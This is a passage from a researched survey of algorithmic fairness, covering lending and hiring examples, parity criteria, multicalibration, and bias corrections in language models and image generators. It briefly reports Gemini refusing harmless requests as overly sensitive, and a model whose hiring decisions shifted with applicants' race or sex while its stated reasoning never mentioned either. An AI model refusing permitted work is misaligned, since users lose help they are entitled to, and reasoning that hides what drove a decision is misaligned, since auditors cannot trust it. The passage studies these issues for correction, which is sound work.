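Under the most accurate parity rule, the lender makes the same decisions about group B as before, so it is hard to see whose treatment has improved. This weakens another defence of equal rates, that the wrong lies in how the lender treats the groups rather than in the resulting distribution. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, argues that demographic parity, equal accuracy and an equal mix of error types all fail because of objections like this one, and that indirect discrimination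 by an algorithm is bad because of the harm it causes. On that view, an auditor would look at a table like the one above.

People in group A may instead complain that the corrected rule holds them to a higher standard. Lippert-Rasmussen tests this kind of complaint with a hiring example in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. A job attracts 500 men and 500 women. Because past sexism kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee that ignores sex correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones. It therefore considers 194 men and 66 women qualified, and it is right about 84% of those men and 27% of those women.

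The committee's verdict therefore means something different for men and for women. Few people would call this unfair to the men, or ask the firm to correct it by hiring a larger share of the men it considers qualified. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that fairness doesn't require calibration, and that equalizing error rates after the fact is acceptable in principle. The example supports the first conclusion better than the second, because the committee never considers sex, whereas a lender with group thresholds has to use group membership to decide.

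### Gains and losses in 44 prediction tasks

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how fairness methods affect each group in practice. They applied eight methods to 44 tasks, which combined five tabular datasets with four kinds of model, and ran each method 20 times per task. Thirty-two of the tasks had one protected attribute, and so one unprivileged group and one privileged group, which the ordinary models tended to favour.

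Across all eight methods, the privileged group's selection rate fell significantly in 52% of cases and rose in 7%. The unprivileged group's selection rate rose in 64% and fell in 3%. The table shows the results for adversarial debiasing and for Hardt and colleagues' equalized odds post-processing, averaged over the 32 tasks.

| | Before | Adversarial debiasing | Equalized odds post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
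| Selection rate, privileged | 48.9% | 46.2% | 46.5% |
| Selection rate, unprivileged | 34.8% | 35.4% | 39.2% |
| True positive rate, privileged | 70.4% | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| True positive rate, unprivileged | 60.5% | 64.9% | 63.1% |
| False positive rate, privileged | 33.4% | 33.4% | 32.3% |
| False positive rate, unprivileged | 22.9% | 23.5% | 28.7% |
| Tasks where the privileged selection rate fell / rose | – | 14 / 4 | 17 / 1 |
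| Tasks where the unprivileged selection rate rose / fell | – | 16 / 4 | 22 / 0 |

The averages only loosely fit Chen and colleagues' description of this pattern as zero-sum. With adversarial debiasing, the privileged group's selection rate fell by more than four times as much as the unprivileged group's rose. With post-processing, the unprivileged group gained more than the privileged group lost. However, the unprivileged group's false positive rate rose by almost six points and its true positive rate by less than three, so much of the gain went to people whose label was unfavourable. Whether that helps them depends on the task. A defendant wrongly labelled low risk benefits from the mistake, but a borrower who is wrongly approved for a loan and then defaults may not.

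Selection rates could change much more in a single task than they did on average. Adversarial debiasing lowered the privileged group's rate from 84.1% to 71.6% in one task, and post-processing raised the unprivileged group's rate from 56.2% to 72.1% in another.

Earlier research on images and text found levelling down. Chen and colleagues recount that Zietlow and co-authors found that fairness methods for image models made predictions worse for every group, especially the privileged one. Maheshwari and co-authors studied images and text with several protected attributes, and found that the methods harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off. Zietlow's team suggested that large networks under a fairness constraint fit their training data almost perfectly and then do badly on new data. Chen and colleagues' tabular models still had an average training error of 9%, and their gains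 and losses followed the same pattern in the training and test data. This is consistent with Zietlow's explanation, though Chen and colleagues didn't vary model size to test it.

As a remedy, they also tested correcting only the unprivileged group's predictions and leaving everyone else's unchanged. They used MirrorFair, which trains a second model on counterfactual data and combines its predictions with the original model's. Compared with applying MirrorFair to everybody, the one-sided version gave the privileged group a higher selection rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and a lower one in 1. The unprivileged group's selection rate did not differ significantly in 31 tasks, and accuracy did not differ significantly in 28. The gap between the two groups' selection rates was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in 1.

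The one-sided version raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 points, against 2.3 with ordinary MirrorFair. Someone has to fund the extra loans or jobs, and an employer with a fixed number of posts can't use the method. Chen and colleagues are therefore too generous in calling it a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one group better off and none worse off. They also tried lowering the unprivileged group's threshold until its selection rate matched the privileged group's, but this was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks.

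The remedy also works only if the correction improves outcomes for the group it is applied to. If the example lender applied its most accurate parity rule to group B alone, nothing would change, because that rule leaves group B's decisions as they were. Applying the equalized odds rule to group B alone would give it the same 124 extra loans without taking any from group A. Accuracy would be 70.3%, slightly higher than the full correction's 69.2%. The gap in true positive rates would fall from 16 points to 11, and the gap in false positive rates from 29 to 12.

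### What an approval is worth

Counting approvals ignores the size of each loan. In *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025) constructed data in which two groups have the same approval rate, but one group asks for $50,000 more per loan. Equalized odds post-processing lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 79.5% and left a funding gap of $25,384 per person. Constraining the average sum lent to each group instead closed the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

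Their method lets the developer choose any measure of how much a decision benefits a person, then uses a linear program to find the best rule that equalizes the average benefit across groups. The hard part is choosing the measure. For example, if one group asks for smaller loans because that is what it wants, lending it less money is not unjust.

The value of a loan also depends on what happens afterwards. In 2018, Lydia Liu and co-authors introduced the idea of delayed impact, the effect of a fairness constraint on people's later circumstances, such as a group's average credit score. The basic model is simple. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. Suppose repayment adds 50 points at the credit bureau and default removes 100. For a borrower who repays with probability s, the expected change is

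50s − 100(1 − s) = 150s − 100,

which is positive only if s is above 2/3.

People in group B whom the lender scores at 0.2 can expect to lose 70 credit score points each if they are approved. Without a correction, group B's average credit score rises by 1 point. If the lender approves 300 of these people to reach parity, the average falls by 20 points instead, and future lenders will be more likely to refuse them. Under equalized odds, it falls by about 8. Group A's average rises by 7 points without a correction and by 10 under the most accurate parity rule, which levels down. That rule denies 180 people in group A the chance to improve their credit scores, but it raises the group's average because people who score 0.6 also lose points on average when approved.

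These results depend on the assumed 50 and 100 points. If a default took away no more points than a repayment added, lending to people who score 0.6 would raise their average. The model also leaves out the effects of a refusal, though a person without a loan may turn to a more expensive lender or give up a plan to start a business. Still, it shows that a selection rate is not enough to determine whether more loans will leave a group better off.

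Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, list neglect of such dynamic effects among the main failures of fair classifiers. They compare it with the aftermath of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in US public schools. In response, new private schools with mostly white pupils opened in the South, and many districts there that merged their schools dismissed qualified Black teachers. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) goes further and argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people.

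### Identical statistics, different causes

Hardt and colleagues used two cases with identical joint distributions to prove that output statistics also can't show why two groups differ. Both cases have groups of equal size and code the group A and the label Y as 1 or −1, where Y = 1 means repayment.

In the profiling case, repayment is related to group through P(Y = 1 | A = a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2a)), which gives repayment rates of 88% for one group and 12% for the other. The lender sees a financial record, X₂, which equals Y plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. It also sees a feature X₁, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, that reveals the group but adds no other information about repayment. The most accurate score is X₁ + X₂, which gives one group a bonus for its language. Equalized odds removes the bonus and leaves X₂ as the score.

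In the wealth case, repayment depends only on wealth, X₃, with P(Y = 1 | X₃ = x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). One group is richer, because wealth in group a is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is a + 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2a)) and a − 1 otherwise. Wealth itself is the most accurate score. Equalized odds replaces it with X₃ − A, which penalises members of the richer group.

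In both cases, the log-odds of repayment are twice the most accurate score. They are 2X₁ from the group plus 2X₂ from the financial record in the profiling case, and 2X₃ in the wealth case. The two cases match because, within each group, X₁ + X₂ also has the same mixture of two normal distributions as X₃.

In both cases, two applicants from different groups can have the same corrected score of 0.5 when their repayment probabilities are 95% and 27%. In the profiling case, they have equally good financial records, and the correction stops the lender from favouring one of them because of a language. In the wealth case, one is much richer than the other, and the correction makes the lender ignore this. Yet both corrections must get the same result under every oblivious criterion. Even a dataset with all three features wouldn't show which case applies, because X₃ = X₁ + X₂ is consistent with both.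 An auditor needs to know what the features mean and what causes what.

The choice of remedy depends on the cause of the inequality. Weerts and colleagues use a framework by Hertweck and co-authors that separates several causes. Suppose women have more late payments on record than men. More women may be single parents with unpredictable expenses, which the framework calls life's bias. Or clerks may excuse men's late payments more readily than women's, which is measurement bias. If the records don't differ but the model's predictions do, the cause is technical bias. A lender can fix measurement bias by correcting its records, and technical bias by training a better model. With life's bias, the lender faces the harder question of whether it should make up for disadvantages it didn't create.

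### Equal error rates on biased labels

Equalized odds assumes that the label means the same thing in every group. Weerts and colleagues give examples from hiring and medicine where this may not hold. A hiring model may learn from prejudiced managers' appraisal scores. If doctors have underdiagnosed a disease in one group, a model that misses the same patients will appear right about them.

The damage depends on which labels are wrong. Suppose clerks recorded one in five of group B's real repayers as defaulters, regardless of score. Group B then has 550 real repayers instead of 440, but the lender still approves 77.3% of them, so equal opportunity would still measure the right thing. However, the false positive rate would appear to be 28.6% when it is really 16.7%.

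Now suppose the clerks were strict only with people in insecure jobs, all of whom score 0.2, and wrongly recorded 100 of them as defaulters. Group B then has 540 real repayers, and the lender approves 340 of them, or 63%, though the rate in the records is still 77.3%. If the lender enforces equal opportunity, it lowers group A's rate to 77.3% and reports that the gap has closed. But 101 repayers in group A have lost their loans, and the true gap is still 14 points.

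The lender can't find this error by examining its own output, because the false records are in both the training data and the audit. Demographic parity avoids the problem by not using the label, but the lender can't use it to tell biased records from a real difference in repayment. The only reliable check is better evidence about the outcome, such as a new review of disputed payments that applies the same rule to everyone.

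### Groups within groups

A rule can be fair to every group on a developer's list and still be unfair to people who belong to two of them. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, half of each are women, and the lender approves every man in group A, every woman in group B and nobody else. The selection rate is 50% in both groups and for both sexes, but no woman in group A and no man in group B gets a loan. Michael Kearns and co-authors described an example like this in 2018 and called the problem fairness gerrymandering.

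Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so 2,000 applicants would leave about two people in each on average. Kearns and co-authors therefore weight each violation by the subgroup's size, which makes the task feasible but gives very small subgroups little protection.

Real corrections can also fail to help the people who most need them. Chen and colleagues tested corrections on 12 tasks with two protected attributes, such as sex and race, and ranked the four resulting subgroups by how often their members had the favourable label. Equalized odds post-processing raised the selection rate of the least favoured subgroup in eight tasks and never lowered it. Adversarial debiasing raised it in four and lowered it in three.

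Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and co-authors proposed in 2018, requires a score to be calibrated within every subgroup in a large collection that the developer specifies. The subgroups can overlap. The algorithm looks for a subgroup whose members share a score that doesn't match their repayment rate, shifts their scores to correct the error, and repeats until it finds no error larger than a tolerance α.

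Each correction makes the scores more accurate. If the people affected are a share γ of the population and their scores are off by d on average, the correction reduces the mean squared error by γd². This error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0. So if every set checked has a share of at least γ, and the algorithm only corrects average errors of at least α, it stops after at most 1/(γα²) corrections. With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the limit is 2,000.

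Suppose 100 of the 500 people in group B who score 0.2 are women, of whom 60 repay, and the other 400 are men, of whom 40 repay. The score is calibrated for group B as a whole but far too low for these women. Multicalibration changes the scores to 0.6 for the women and 0.1 for the men. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender now approves the 100 women, and group B's true positive rate rises from 77.3% to 90.9%. Accuracy rises by one point and nobody loses a loan.

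This is the opposite of levelling down, but multicalibration doesn't guarantee such a result. If the people in group B who score 0.6 were 150 women with a repayment rate of 80% and 150 men with a rate of 40%, the men would lose their loans and the gap with group A would widen. Multicalibration is designed to make scores accurate, not to equalize rates, so like ordinary calibration it conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. It also relies on the recorded labels and protects only the subgroups the developer includes.

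### Leaving decisions to chance

Equalized odds often requires a lottery. Under the lender's rule, an applicant's chance of a loan is as follows.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 25% |

Both groups have a true positive rate of 82.9%, but no individual repayer has an 82.9% chance of a loan. Castro and Loi make this point in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* against the philosopher Sune Holm, who had used John Broome's principle of fairness to justify equal error rates. They argue that Broome's principle here calls for equal chances for actual individuals, whereas the parity criteria only fix ratios within a population. Some odds are also open to only one group, since nobody in group A has a 25% chance and nobody in group B has a 63% chance. The same pattern appears in the credit data that Small and colleagues studied.

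Chance can also make a rule less arbitrary. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) considers a group whose members all have a probability of 0.51, while everyone else has 0.49. A fixed threshold of 0.5 selects the whole group and nobody else, although the two probabilities hardly differ. If the decision-maker instead draws each person's threshold uniformly at random between 0.4 and 0.6, the chance of selection becomes 55% for members of the group and 45% for everyone else. In general, when thresholds are drawn uniformly from a range of width 2Δ, the difference between two people's chances of selection is at most 1/(2Δ) times the difference between their probabilities. The drawback is more variation between individuals, since two people with the same probability can now get different decisions. The paper calls adding such randomness undesirable, but notes that courts already have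 some because they randomly assign defendants to harsher or more lenient judges.

A random threshold gives people with nearly equal scores nearly equal chances, while the lender's lottery gives people with equal scores different chances if they belong to different groups.

Within a group, a lottery is easiest to defend when there are fewer loans than people with equal claims to them. Other ways of breaking the tie, such as by date of application or neighbourhood, could introduce a new bias. But the example lender can afford to approve all 300 people in group A who score 0.6, as it did before the correction. It refuses 110 of them only to match a statistic, and any reason it gave them would apply equally to the 190 it approves.

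## Output correction in language models and image generators

A company can now make predictions without training its own model. A lender, for example, can describe an applicant in words and ask a general-purpose language model whether that person will repay a loan. If the model is closed, like OpenAI's GPT-4o, the lender can't retrain it or look inside it. The lender receives only text and sometimes the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that text.

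The simplest way to correct bias is to ask for fairness in the prompt. This doesn't reliably achieve demographic parity, even if the model follows instructions perfectly. A selection rate depends on all the decisions together, but a model that judges one applicant at a time has no record of how many others from the same group it has already rejected.

### A small fair classifier on top of a closed model

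In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) use the language model only to estimate probabilities. To predict income under equalized odds, they ask it multiple-choice questions about whether a person earns more than $50,000, what the person's race is if they do, and what it is if they don't. They record the probability of each option rather than the answer the model would pick. Multiplying the probability of each income answer by the probability of each race given that answer yields an estimated probability for every combination of group (race) and label (income).

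Suppose a language model gives one of the example lender's applicants a 60% chance of repaying. It also gives the applicant an 80% chance of belonging to group A if they repay and a 70% chance of belonging to group A if they default. The four combinations of repayment and group then have these probabilities.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repays | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Defaults | 0.28 | 0.12 |

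The best attribute-blind rule needs nothing else. This applicant has a 76% chance of belonging to group A. The threshold under the lender's attribute-blind parity rule (see the section on access to group membership) is therefore 0.69, and the lender refuses the applicant.

The raw probabilities can change with the wording of the prompt, so Xian and colleagues first calibrate them, using logistic regression on people whose group and label are known. They then train a small fair classifier on the calibrated values, without changing the language model. They try three algorithms: the reductions approach, a penalty on the distance between score distributions, and a post-processing method.

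They tested three open models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Gemma 3) and GPT-4o on five datasets.

| Dataset | Prediction | Protected attribute | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | sex | 2,000 |
| ACSIncome | income above $50,000 | race, five groups | 10,000 |
| COMPAS | reoffending | race, two groups | 2,000 |
| BiasBios | occupation, from a short biography | sex | 20,000 |
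| CivilComments | whether an online comment is toxic | religions mentioned | 20,000 |

The fairness criteria varied by dataset and included demographic parity, equalized odds, and equality of only the true positive rates or only the false positive rates. Xian and colleagues summarised each method's accuracy across a range of fairness gaps in one number that gives small gaps more weight. On all four models, the fair classifiers generally achieved better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than an uncorrected baseline, and more capable language models tended to do better.

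With the open models, the researchers could also train the same fair algorithms on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each text. The predicted probabilities gave better results than the embeddings and, in some cases, than the dataset's original columns, probably because they give the classifier fewer inputs. On Adult, the method uses 4 probabilities, compared with 97 columns in the processed dataset and 4,096 values in the smaller Llama model's embeddings. A classifier with 4,096 inputs and 2,000 training examples overfits easily.

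On Adult, the probabilities worked best with fewer than about 1,000 training examples. With more data the original columns did better, and with the most data the embeddings did best. Four numbers can't hold all the information a fair rule might use, a limit that Woodworth and colleagues identified for post-processing in general.

When Xian and colleagues asked the language models only about the label and not the group, results got worse in nearly all cases. COMPAS and BiasBios were exceptions. On COMPAS, asking about the group helped little because the models' answers were poor predictors of race, with a balanced accuracy of about 66%. On BiasBios, the probabilities of the 28 occupations alone predicted a person's sex with 88% accuracy, so a separate question added little.

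The method deletes race from an applicant's record and then has a language model guess it. A company could call the resulting rule attribute-blind, but Lipton and his co-authors' objection to treating people differently through proxies for race would still apply.

### When the token probabilities are hidden

When Xian and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a yes-or-no question but may not cover 28 occupations. The researchers gave every missing option a log probability of −50, which treats it as practically impossible.

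Some interfaces return no probabilities. Xian and colleagues suggest asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers, or asking it to state its confidence, but they tested neither. Counting takes many calls. If the true probability is 0.6, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, and reducing that to one point takes 2,400 answers. The method uses three questions about each person in the Adult dataset, so this precision would take 7,200 calls per person.

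Counting also fails when the model's answers hardly vary. If it answers "yes" 100 times out of 100 for each of two applicants, the count can't show which is the safer borrower. The lender then has no more to go on than if a vendor supplied only yes or no, and any correction has to choose at random among applicants with the same count.

### Language models against ordinary classifiers

Most attempts to make language models fair on tabular data adjust the examples in the prompt. These examples are records of a few people with known outcomes. The developer might include equal numbers from each group, or change some labels from unfavourable to favourable.

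*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such methods with eight traditional ones, including adversarial debiasing and equalized odds post-processing. The prompts gave GPT-4o-mini 16 examples, while the traditional methods trained on 80% of each dataset. The table shows the averages for each set of eight methods on three of the six tasks.

| Task | Accuracy, traditional | Accuracy, language model | Gap in selection rates, traditional | Gap in selection rates, language model |
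|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 83.4% | 78.5% | 10.8 points | 15.4 points |
| COMPAS, race | 64.0% | 59.0% | 11.6 | 38.9 |
| Credit card default, age | 80.8% | 67.5% | 3.5 | 6.8 |

About 78% of the people in the credit data did not default, so the prompted model was less accurate than a rule that predicts repayment for everyone. The COMPAS results are more worrying because GPT-4o-mini, with no examples and no correction, had a gap of 61 points between racial groups, compared with 29 for the ordinary models. Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed this, since GPT-4o-mini was about as accurate as the ordinary models (64.3% against 64.6%).

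Li and colleagues repeated the Adult tasks with stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking), and the traditional methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons.

Earlier studies had reported much better results for prompting. Li and colleagues attribute part of the difference to test sets that contain equal numbers of every combination of group and label. Moving from such a set to a random sample of Adult more than doubled the average gap in selection rates. An increase is expected because balanced test sets, unlike real applicant pools, give every group the same base rate and so remove the part of the gap that comes from unequal base rates.

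The equal opportunity gap also rose by half, which is harder to interpret. Balancing shouldn't change a true positive rate, because that rate covers only people with Y = 1. But a random sample of 512 people from Adult includes only about 19 women with high incomes, compared with 128 in the balanced set. With so few women, the measured gap can be large by chance, and averaging absolute values doesn't cancel out this error.

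Li and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on the full training data. The fine-tuned models did much better than prompted ones, but they were significantly fairer than the traditional methods in none of the comparisons and predicted significantly better in only 37.5% of them.

These results are consistent with those of Xian and colleagues, whose method was not in the comparison. Xian and colleagues found an advantage for language models when labelled data is scarce, while Li and colleagues gave the traditional methods tens of thousands of records from Adult and the credit data. A lender with a large file of past customers has little reason to replace an ordinary classifier with a language model, but a clinic with only 300 patient records might have good reason to.

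### Parity when the output is text

A chatbot's reply has no score to threshold and usually no label to compare it with. Demographic parity can still apply if the whole reply counts as the decision. It then requires the distribution of replies to be the same for every group of users. Nobody could then infer a user's group from the reply, which is the condition that adversarial debiasing tries to create.

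Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, tested language models that answer questions for libraries. They wrote emails asking, for example, how to upload a résumé, and signed them with names drawn for 12 combinations of sex and race. Three small open models replied in the role of a librarian. The researchers then trained classifiers to guess the sender's sex or race from the words in the reply.

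The classifiers couldn't detect race in any model. They detected sex in one model, in one of the two kinds of library, and the difference came from the salutation. An auditor can check which words produced such a result and distinguish a greeting like "Dear Ms Chen" from shorter or worse advice.

The result for race is weaker than it looks because Wang and colleagues drew first names according to sex but not race. Only the surname indicated race, and many surnames common among Black Americans are also common among white Americans. The emails therefore barely revealed race, so a classifier couldn't recover it from the replies. The test also covers only word choice. Wang and colleagues treat it as a first screen because, as they point out, two replies with similar wording can differ in accuracy or in the usefulness of the sources they recommend.

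Full parity isn't always desirable either. If a user says she is pregnant and asks about a medicine, the right answer depends on her pregnancy. Parity makes sense only for questions whose best answer is the same for everyone, and somebody has to decide which questions those are.

### Diversifying the people in generated images

With image generators, the concern is usually who appears in the picture, not who asked for it. A model trained on images from the web may show almost only men when someone asks for a chief executive. Parity requires choosing among several possible targets. For pictures of nurses in the United States, equal representation would mean that half are women, while matching the actual profession would mean nearly nine in ten.

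Developers have often corrected bias in image generators without retraining the model, by changing the prompt before it reaches the model. In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique for DALL·E 2 that applied when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. OpenAI said that in its own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied.

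Adding "man" or "woman" to an image prompt with equal probability is a form of randomized post-processing. If the image model follows the prompt, about half of the pictures show women, regardless of what the model would have drawn otherwise. The model's own associations don't change, and anyone who can send it an unaltered prompt will see them.

The hard part of output correction is deciding when to apply it. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in response to requests for German soldiers in 1943. On 22 February, Google stopped it from generating images of people. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range is clearly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless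 requests because it treated them as sensitive.

Raghavan explained that someone who asks for a picture of football players may want a range of people, but someone who asks for a Black teacher, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. Google had wanted parity for prompts that leave the group open, but had also applied it to prompts that determine the group. This mistake resembles the conflict between demographic parity and a perfect predictor, because in both cases the rule overrides a correct answer to reach the required mix.

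A better rule would first estimate whether the prompt specifies a demographic group by name, description or historical context. That estimate can't always be right, so the rule will sometimes misrepresent history by intervening too readily or let stereotypes return by intervening too rarely.

Google resumed generating images of people in late August 2024, at first for paying subscribers, using a newer model called Imagen 3. It still excluded photorealistic images of identifiable people and any images of minors. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that image generation in GPT-4o represented groups better than its earlier tools did, but that problems remained.

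### Models that pass explicit tests

A language model can also give unbiased answers to direct questions and still be biased in other tasks. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, using models that are now several generations old. On a standard benchmark of questions that can't be answered from the information given, GPT-4 correctly said there wasn't enough information 98% of the time.

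Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-4 a task adapted from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with other concepts. The prompt listed 16 words and asked the model to write "black" or "white" after each. In one typical response, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Across eight models, they found significant associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

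Bai and colleagues also tested decisions, because word lists do not harm anyone directly. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for a job as an executive and the other for a job as a secretary. It tended to recommend the white candidate as the executive. The bias was much smaller when they asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. In a forced comparison, the only neutral answer is to refuse, which the models did in 20% of tests.

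A one-point increase in the association score, on a scale from −1 to 1, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same conversation, so its word pairings may have influenced the decision that followed, which weakens this evidence. Bai and colleagues present the association test as a way to find areas that need investigation. They don't necessarily want a model to score zero, since such a model might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

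Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They then asked about the person who wrote it, without mentioning race. GPT-4's strongest associations with the dialect were all negative, although it gave only positive descriptions when asked openly about African Americans.

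The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, chose the death penalty for them more often. Texts with errors or in other dialects did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard English can't explain it. Hofmann and colleagues found that training on human feedback widened the gap between the models' statements about the group and their judgments of its dialect, because it corrected only the statements.

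### Indirect cues in newer models

More recent tests find the same split, though it is smaller in the best commercial models. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) takes questions from the benchmark that GPT-4 had passed and replaces each group label with a cue. An old man and a young man become Person A with wrinkles and Person B with smooth skin. The question might be who has trouble remembering things, and unless the story gives the answer, the correct reply is that nobody can tell.

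The bias score in the table is 0 if a model always gives that reply, or if half its guesses fit the stereotype and half go against it. The score is 1 if every reply fits the stereotype.

| Model | Correct, group stated | Correct, group implied | Bias score, stated | Bias score, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
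| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

When the cues were irrelevant, such as a blue pen, the open models were right at least 93% of the time, so the new format alone doesn't explain their errors. GPT-5-mini guessed in more than half of the cases with implied groups, but judging from its score, only about 58% of those guesses fitted the stereotype, compared with about 71% for the open models and 50% by chance. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between guessing without enough information and relying on a stereotype, which are separate faults.

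Vedula and colleagues also tested three prompt-based corrections. Telling the open models to avoid stereotypes lowered their average bias score from 0.31 to 0.13, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it by the same amount. Including five worked examples lowered it to 0.06, but the examples came from the same dataset as the test questions, so they may mainly have taught the models when to answer "unknown" on this test. Caste bias was the most persistent; its score fell from 0.60 to 0.23 with the examples.

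Many newer models reason at length before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' word task on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

| Model family | Association score, no reasoning | Association score, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
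| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop, but Claude's score fell by more than two-thirds within a single model. Apsel and Jones found no similar reduction for associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone of the word "cause", so reasoning doesn't weaken associations in general. A plausible explanation is that it gives some models a chance to recognise a stereotype and apply what they learned in safety training.

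Bias can still grow when a language model judges two people together. Bai and colleagues found this for names, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports the same for dialect. The paper leaves open how far this affects real decisions, but ranking applicants against each other is an obvious way to use a language model in hiring.

### Anti-bias prompts in hiring

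Companies already use language models to screen résumés, and the direction of the models' bias has changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications. Among OpenAI's models, one from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points, and one from 2026 showed no racial gap. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or neither sex. A correction fitted to the 2023 model would have made the 2024 model's racial bias worse.

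Removing names from résumés doesn't eliminate bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that 18 models could infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke, and gender from hobbies, in résumés written for the Singapore job market. Résumés with cues for Chinese or white men got better outcomes than those with cues for Malay or Indian women. Asking the models to give reasons did not reliably reduce the gap and increased it in some.

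Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias prompts still work under realistic conditions. They gave models real résumés with names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In a bare setting, these warnings kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

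They then added ordinary details about the employer, such as its name, location and text from its careers page. With Meta as the employer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

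Asking the model to reason before deciding removed the gap in the Meta setting, but the gap returned when the prompt told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. Its reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it would not have helped an auditor find the bias.

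### Editing activations instead of outputs

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the numbers inside the network, its activations, while it reads the résumé. At each layer they average the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1. They then find the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction and replace every activation v with

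v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the average activations along the direction u are 3 for one group and 1 for the other. Activations at 2.7 and 0.8 both move to the midpoint, 2, while their components at right angles to u stay the same. The network can then no longer use position along u to distinguish the groups. Karvonen and Marks apply the same method to sex.

In four open models, the edit reduced gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting and usually to less than 1. The directions came from short artificial texts with explicit cues, yet the edit also worked on real résumés in which the only cue was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. This is much better evidence that the edit works than success on the data used to build it.

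The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for two versions of Gemma 3. Deleting the direction without moving activations to the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Fixing one direction also doesn't prove that the group information is gone, as Elazar and Goldberg's experiments with attackers showed for adversarial training. The hiring tests covered only two racial groups and mostly lacked job descriptions.

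These tests also differ from demographic parity because they check whether changing the name on a résumé changes the decision. The example lender, which ignores group membership, would pass such a test despite its 30-point gap in selection rates. An edit that makes a model ignore race will likewise leave a gap if the groups' résumés differ. Using a different threshold for each group could close that gap, but the model would then fail the test.

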